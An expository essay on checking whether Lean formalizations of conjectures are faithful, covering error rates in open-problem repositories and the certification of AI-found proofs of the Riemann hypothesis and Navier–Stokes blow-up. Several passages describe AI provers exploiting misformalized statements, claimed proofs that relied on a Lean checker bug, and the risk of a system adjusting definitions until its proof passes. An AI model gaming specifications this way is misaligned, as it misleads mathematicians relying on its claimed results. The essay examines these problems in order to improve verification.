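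The sample contains no open problems, so we have to guess how far its error rate applies to them. There is some reason to expect a higher rate, because a statement with a proof cannot be unprovable, and every open problem lacks a proof. About half of the repository's non-open statements now have a complete proof there. If the sample was similar, its four unprovable statements all came from the half without proofs, and the rate in that half was about 8%.

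On the other hand, research teams aim their strongest provers at the open statements, and each success leads to an inspection. The sample also includes many test statements about new definitions, which may contain different kinds of errors from conjectures. Firsching and colleagues also froze a random sample of 100 open statements, but they report no similar audit of it. An error rate of around 10–20% for open problems seems plausible to me as a working assumption, but the evidence doesn't rule out a rate well outside that range.

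### Is a quick proof still a sign of error?

If inspections of successful attacks mainly reveal misformalizations, a prover's success on an open problem is more likely to come from an error in the formal statement than from a discovery. But provers now solve real open problems too. In their first attempts, on modest budgets, Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and the more elaborate AlphaProof Nexus solved none of the 100 sampled open statements. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, one follows from the solution of a related conjecture, and three had already been settled in the literature.

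Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report running AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 open Erdős statements then in the repository. It resolved nine (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement was faithful.

These findings are compatible because they concern different provers. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran AlphaProof alone on the nine statements, and it solved none. If AlphaProof alone proves a well-known conjecture during a routine check, an error is still the most likely explanation. That inference is much weaker for a system that has already solved such problems, especially if the proof cost hundreds of dollars.

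The share of a prover's successes that are spurious depends on how many open problems it can solve legitimately. For a rough calculation, suppose that 7 in 100 open statements are false or too weak because of an error, as in the audited sample, and that a prover exploits every one of these errors. If it can also solve 13 in 100 open problems legitimately, about a third of its successes (7 of 20) are spurious, and the share rises to 100% if it can't solve any legitimately.

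The observed share of faulty statements varies between collections. Moalla and colleagues ran their prover on 236 open targets and settled eight. Their audit of the repository lists at least nine statements with defects. One of these is Erdős Problem 507, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The Lean version allowed a triangle to use the same point twice, which gives it area 0. By contrast, a human review found no misformalizations among the 44 integer-sequence conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus proved.

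Less is known about the later attempts on the same 492 integer-sequence conjectures. *OEIS Open* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them with a limit of $50 per conjecture, but its author didn't review the statements and expects misformalized ones to be easier to resolve than correct ones. A second program rechecked the 147 solutions and rejected five, all for conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect.

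### What to look for in a successful attack

The proof often helps distinguish an error from a discovery. A counterexample at n = 0 or n = 1 suggests a missing condition, since the person who made the conjecture would probably have noticed it. By contrast, one of the most expensive results in *OEIS Open* is a counterexample that nobody would find by checking boundary cases. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2013 that the numbers 2ᵏ − k leave every possible remainder on division by n before k reaches 2(pₙ − 1), where pₙ is the n-th prime. The model refuted this at n = 550,172.

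A counterexample at a small n can still be hard to verify. Another conjecture in the set predicts the order of any finite group whose number of automorphisms is a given term of a sequence. It fails at n = 2, but the counterexample is a group of order 1,458, and proving that the group has exactly 2,187 automorphisms takes substantial work.

A long proof doesn't establish that the formal statement is right. AlphaProof Nexus solved a real-valued version of Problem 57 on Ben Green's list, which asks whether two spaces of functions on a commutative group are the same. Green explained that the question was meant for complex-valued functions. The team then used numerical calculation to find a candidate counterexample to the complex version on the group of integers modulo 3, and the prover confirmed it.

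People should therefore run the prover again after correcting a statement. Erdős Problem 125 concerns sums of two numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. It asks whether these sums have positive density among the whole numbers. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof for a Lean version that used exact density. After the source was changed to lower density, the prover settled the new version as well, giving a genuine solution. Two of Moalla and colleagues' eight results are also proofs of graph theory conjectures whose Lean statements they first had to repair.

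An apparent success can also come from a fault in the checking, in which case it is not evidence about the statement. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the `apply?` command could make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

### What a failed attack leaves open

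A statement may be wrong even if every attempt to break it fails. Half of the unfaithful statements in the audit were at least as hard as the intended ones, so there is no particular reason to expect a prover to settle them. For example, the Lean versions of Erdős Problems 566 and 567 used the size Ramsey number where the source used the ordinary Ramsey number. The ordinary Ramsey number of a graph G is the smallest n for which every two-colouring of the edges of the complete graph on n vertices contains a copy of G in one colour. The size Ramsey number is the smallest number of edges in any graph with this property. Both are serious subjects, and failure to settle a question about one doesn't suggest that the question should have been about the other.

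Extra hypotheses can be just as hard to notice. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a problem from a 1990 competition whose Lean version assumed that three expressions were not zero, which contestants had to work out for themselves. The assumptions made the problem easier, but it still required a proof, so a successful solution would not look suspicious.

A false statement can survive attempts to disprove it. AlphaProof made ten runs on the audited sample at each of two search budgets and never found a disproof, although four of the statements were unprovable. This is a poor result for a check meant to find false statements, though the test was harder than checking new drafts because provers had probably already exposed the easiest errors before Firsching and colleagues drew the sample.

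The prover's instructions affect how much its failure tells us. Moalla and colleagues' prompt lets the model switch to a disproof only if it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous argument, and never just because a proof seems hard. This is sensible for a system meant to persist with difficult proofs, but it probably makes the system worse at finding errors. Someone who wants to validate a statement should also run a search devoted to refuting it, and another that tries to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.

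A person who reads a failed proof attempt learns that the prover got stuck, but usually not whether the problem is hard or the statement is wrong. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the most promising unfinished proofs from AlphaProof Nexus. Many relied on an unproved lemma that restated the original problem, and others relied on theorems that the model had invented.

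## How statements were vouched for when the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes blow-up were proved

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the first proof of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It was a Lean library of about 17 million lines, with no readable paper. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge conceded that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Unlike the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had published in July, the proof could not be checked by hand, so accepting it meant trusting Lean's checkers and one short formal statement.

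Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, with both a written account and a Lean version. That proof also used an existing statement, but the definitions behind it had been in use for a much shorter time.

### Mathlib's statement, clause by clause

When the real part of s is greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

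Exactly one differentiable function extends it to all the other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib states it as follows, set out here over several lines:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
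    (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line names a claim without asserting it, so the definition needs no `sorry`. The second introduces a complex number `s` at which zeta is 0. The third excludes the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so `n + 1` runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on. Writing `-2 * n` instead would also exclude s = 0, harmlessly, because ζ(0) is −1/2. In the last line, `s.re` is a real number, so Lean treats `1 / 2` as one half and does not round it down to 0.

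Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that Loeffler first announced the statement without the clause `s ≠ 1`. At s = 1 the series is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and no other value makes sense there, but a Lean function still needs a value at every complex number. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if Mathlib's value at 1 happened to be 0, then s = 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be trivially false.

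Nobody had chosen the value deliberately. Mathlib first uses an integral to define a function Λ₀ that makes sense everywhere, and then sets

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s).

Finally, it multiplies Λ(s) by π^(s/2)/Γ(s/2), where Γ is the gamma function, to get ζ(s). At s = 1, Lean takes 1/(1 − 1) to be 0, so Λ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1. The multiplier is 1 there, so ζ(1) has the same value. Loeffler and Stoll calculated that this value is (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, and proved in Lean that it is not 0. The first version was therefore correct, but by luck. The extra clause doesn't change the claim, but with it readers don't need to know the value of ζ(1).

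Other statements still depend on that value. The American Institute of Mathematics file of open problems includes the conjecture that every zero of zeta is simple, meaning that the derivative at each zero is not 0. Its Lean version does not exclude s = 1. Lean sets a function's derivative to 0 wherever the function is not differentiable, so the statement would have been false if ζ(1) had been 0.

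Readers found this gap, and a calculation then showed it was harmless. Omitting the clause could only have made the statement too strong, which would not have undermined a proof like Alpöge's.

### What the facts about zeta exclude

The five lines are easy to read, but the definition of `riemannZeta` is not. Loeffler and Stoll's route to it uses Fourier analysis and about 900 lines on theta functions, followed by another 3,300 lines on extending zeta and its relatives and proving their symmetry. Few number theorists will read all that. They can look instead at what Mathlib proves about the result. Four of these facts are especially useful:

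| Fact proved in Mathlib | A wrong definition it excludes | A wrong definition it allows |
|---|---|---|
| ζ(2) = π²/6 | The series with alternating signs, whose value at 2 is π²/12 | The constant function π²/6 |
| Euler's product over the primes, for real part above 1 | Any function with a wrong value in that region | The series, with the value 0 wherever it does not converge |
| The functional equation, which relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s) | The series with 0 elsewhere | The function that is 0 everywhere |
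| No zeros with real part 1 or more | The function that is 0 everywhere | The constant function 1 |

A formalizer could easily make the mistake of defining zeta by its series alone. Mathlib gives a sum the value 0 if it does not converge absolutely, so zeta would be 0 at every s with real part at most 1, and s = 0 would be a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. This definition gives the right value at 2 and satisfies Euler's product, but it fails the functional equation, which at s = 2 requires ζ(−1) to be −1/12 rather than 0.

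Mathlib proves that its zeta function equals Euler's product at every point with real part above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Complex analysis allows only one function with both properties, so the two theorems identify zeta everywhere except at s = 1. A reader who accepts them does not need to read Mathlib's construction of zeta, just as a reader of the Liquid Tensor Experiment could identify the real numbers from three facts. Because the theorems are general, they do not leave infinitely many cases unchecked, as tests at finitely many sample points would.

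None of this tests the other clauses of the definition. If its last line were `s.re < 1`, every fact about zeta would still be true, but the "Riemann hypothesis" would follow from the fourth fact in the table, which mathematicians have known since the 1890s. Someone still has to read the five lines, but given the facts about zeta, that reading is enough.

### The version with the eta function

A separate Lean statement of the hypothesis is several years older than Alpöge's proof. Gomes and Kontorovich, in *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, used Dirichlet's eta function,

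η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …

The alternating signs make this series converge whenever s has positive real part, so there is no need to extend the function. Their statement is that if the real part of s lies strictly between 0 and 1 and η(s) = 0, then the real part is 1/2. *Introduction to Formalization*, Gomes's 2020 project page at DIMACS, shows how they built up the statement, from absolute values and Cauchy sequences to the real and complex numbers, then eta, then the hypothesis. They assumed a list of properties of numbers, exponentials and logarithms.

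On paper, the two versions are equivalent because

η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) · ζ(s).

The first factor is 0 only if s has real part 1. Eta and zeta therefore have the same zeros in the strip where the real part of s is strictly between 0 and 1, and the eta version follows from Mathlib's. The converse also requires that every nontrivial zero of zeta lies in that strip. The fourth fact in the table excludes zeros with real part 1 or more. The functional equation then shows that the only zeros with real part 0 or less are the trivial ones.

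The word "strictly" is necessary because the first factor, and therefore eta, is 0 at 1 + 2πi/log 2 (about 1 + 9.06i). If Gomes and Kontorovich had allowed real part 1, their statement would have been false, and an attempt to prove the two versions equivalent would have failed at that point.

Loeffler and Stoll wrote in 2025 that it would be interesting to formalize the equivalence, but they had not attempted it. Now that Mathlib's version has been proved, a proof of the equivalence would be evidence for the statement only if it did not use Alpöge's theorem. Nobody cited such a proof when vouching for the statement in November, so comparing independent formalizations played almost no part in the judgment that it was correct.

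### What the communities certified

On 12 November, eight days before the proof appeared, Buzzard posted four questions on the Xena Project blog to ask about any proof described as checked in Lean. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, the questions are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

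The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions in a joint statement on 21 November, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reprinted in full. Their answers were:

1. The statement is Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, which experts in Lean and number theory have carefully vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same file of exported proof.
3. The community wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the statement. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found that the two were exactly the same.
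4. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The third check is necessary because one of the library's 175,187 files could define a different claim under the name `RiemannHypothesis`, and the final theorem would look the same to a reader. A short file that imports only Mathlib rules this out. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, contributors had already argued for such files because they give a comparison tool a clear target.

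This comparison is much stricter than an equivalence proof, since it requires the same expression with the same definitions behind it.

The exact-match check compares one Lean statement with another. If the last clause of Mathlib's statement had been `s.re < 1`, the code could still have compiled, the tools could still have reported an exact match and every kernel could still have accepted the proof. Only the judgment of experts rules out such an error. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the communities as certifying that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. Their certification of the statement rests on expert judgment, while that of the proof can also rest on the kernel checks.

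The joint statement does not name the experts or describe how they checked the definition. For this problem, the public record makes up for much of that, because Loeffler and Stoll had published the definition's weak point and its repair, and anyone can look up the facts that identify zeta. An equally brief assurance about a newer definition would deserve less trust.

### Sutherland's checks on the theorem

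Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of the verification. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland compiled every file and ran several checkers. The nanoda checker took about 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the library assuming the hypothesis somewhere. A few reruns, including one of the full export in the official kernel, were still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

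The comparison covered five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Some of them concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function's but with periodic coefficients given by a character. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the generalized result covers all these functions, but not the wider families to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis. The name "the generalized Riemann hypothesis" is therefore ambiguous unless the version is specified.

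Someone needs to read the generalized statement separately. The L-function that sums 1/nˢ over odd n equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ) · ζ(s), so it has extra zeros at multiples of 2πi/log 2, where the real part is 0. Copying Mathlib's five lines and replacing zeta with an arbitrary Dirichlet L-function would therefore give a false statement. Alpöge's theorem cannot contain that mistake, since it has a valid proof. However, a clause that excludes too many zeros would make the theorem too weak, and the kernel would still accept the proof. Setting the period to 1 gives back zeta, which tests the statement in one case, but zeta has none of these extra zeros to exclude.

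Sutherland also checked whether the proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This test addresses the main remaining worry, that the formal statement is too weak. Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent form that shows why such a test is useful. For every whole number n from 1 upward, let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of each n add up to at most

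H + e^H · log H.

For n = 2, the divisors add up to 3, which is below the bound of about 3.32. Before November nobody could prove this inequality for all n, so deriving it in Lean from Alpöge's theorem would be a strength check.

Such a derivation would also bypass Mathlib's zeta function. Someone who distrusted `riemannZeta` could check the Lean version of the inequality, which involves only divisors, fractions, exponentials and logarithms, and then deduce the Riemann hypothesis on paper using Lagarias's theorem. This would work even if Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis were wrong.

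### Navier–Stokes and the four alternatives

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,

together with the condition that the fluid neither expands nor contracts. Here ν > 0 measures viscosity and f is an outside force. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point.

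Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | Three-dimensional space with a repeating pattern | None | Same as A |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Smooth force allowed | For some smooth start and force, no flow stays smooth forever |
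| D | Three-dimensional space with a repeating pattern | Smooth force allowed | Same as C |

In A and C, the starting velocity and any force must also fade quickly at large distances, and the flow must have bounded energy.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the proof of C and D on 8 September. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes the construction, in which the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis.

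A and C could both be true. The negation of A is that some flow breaks down with no force. That would imply C, because C allows the force to be zero, but C doesn't imply the negation of A. If a formalizer had stated the problem as a choice between A and its negation, OpenAI's proof would not have answered it.

Mathematicians and science writers accepted the forced case as an answer to the official problem. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), called the solution "an incredible accomplishment", and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the prize problem as solved. The public dispute was largely about credit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related equations, continuing a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician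 just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, the same day as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

C and D were easy to accept as a solution because the official text lists them. Without such a text, people could have argued for a long time about whether a forced breakdown was what specialists meant.

### Definitions written for one problem

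The Navier–Stokes statement that OpenAI used came from *Formal Conjectures*. It needs its own definitions of a smooth solution, an admissible force and bounded energy, which have been used far less than the definition of zeta. Loeffler and Stoll used zeta and related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and another project built on their work to prove the prime number theorem. A seriously wrong definition of zeta would probably have hindered those proofs.

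An error in the definition of an admissible force could make C trivial. Anyone can write down a flow that becomes infinitely fast at some time T and then rearrange the equation to find the force it needs:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p.

This force is smooth before T, but it normally becomes infinite at T too, so the official problem excludes it. If the Lean definition required smoothness only while the flow lasted, almost any such flow would prove C. The real problem is hard because the terms on the right must grow without limit while their sum stays smooth. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the very large terms cancel in this way in OpenAI's construction.

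The definition of a solution needs testing too, because C is the claim that no solution exists. If the definition were contradictory, nothing would satisfy it and C would be trivially true. A short test lemma rules this out by showing that, with no force, a fluid that starts at rest can stay at rest. A harder test is to restate C in two dimensions, where mathematicians have proved that smooth flows with smooth forces do not break down. The two-dimensional version should therefore be false, and a proof of it would show that the definition is faulty.

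In the repeating case, D, a formalizer also has to decide whether the pressure must repeat along with the velocity, a choice that takes knowledge of the equations to notice. If the pressure need not repeat, the whole fluid can have the same velocity a(t) everywhere, with pressure −a′(t) · x. This satisfies the equation with no force, so a fluid at rest could start to move by itself. Allowing such flows makes D harder to prove, because there are more flows to rule out. A proof of that version would therefore also prove the version in which the pressure must repeat, but the reverse doesn't follow.

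The Hopf problem shows how a wrong definition can give the right answer in nearby cases. It asks whether the six-dimensional sphere can have a complex structure, meaning local complex coordinates that fit together consistently. An *almost complex structure* is a weaker notion: a way to multiply directions at each point by i, where the multiplication need not come from complex coordinates. Armand Borel and Jean-Pierre Serre proved that only the two- and six-dimensional spheres have an almost complex structure. Since the two-dimensional sphere also has a complex structure, the weaker definition gives the right answer for every sphere except possibly the six-dimensional one.

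A formalizer who mistakenly wrote "almost complex structure" instead of "complex structure" would therefore get the right answer for every sphere except the six-dimensional one in the problem. For that sphere, the faulty statement would be an old theorem with an explicit construction. Testing the definition on other spheres could not reveal the mistake. Testing it on the connected sum of three complex projective planes would, because this four-dimensional space has an almost complex structure but no complex one. Choosing that example requires a geometer's knowledge.

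### Fixing the statement before the proof

OpenAI's system found its Navier–Stokes argument first, then spent another 17 hours turning it into a Lean proof of an existing formal statement. If it had also written the statement during those hours, it could have adjusted a definition until the proof went through, perhaps without anyone intending it. Alpöge's proof also used an existing statement, `RiemannHypothesis`, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in print more than a year before.

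Fixing the statement in advance matters more now that mathematicians announce results before they can explain them. Fortnow observes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Until then, the formal statement may be the only part of the work that outsiders can read. A commenter on Fortnow's post thought a Lean proof was more likely to fail because the statement was coded wrongly than because Lean had a bug.

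People had to judge the formal statement in OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, after the proof. Solving the prize problem requires showing both that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists then checked whether the model's Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied.

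Peter Woit disagreed in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He quotes a passage of the official problem description that excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part unless the prover also establishes further properties of the theory, and he argues that OpenAI proved just this kind of existence. Neither a kernel nor a comparison tool can settle which theorem counts as the existence part. A Lean statement that physicists and mathematicians had agreed on beforehand would have narrowed the dispute, though they would first have had to agree on what "existence" requires.

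A statement fixed in advance can still be unfaithful. People who run a prover cannot alter a statement that others have fixed, but they can choose which one to attack. OpenAI tried its model on several prize problems, and Navier–Stokes alone offers four targets, of which the two with a force were solved. A solved statement therefore needs another careful reading, even if it was public long before the proof.
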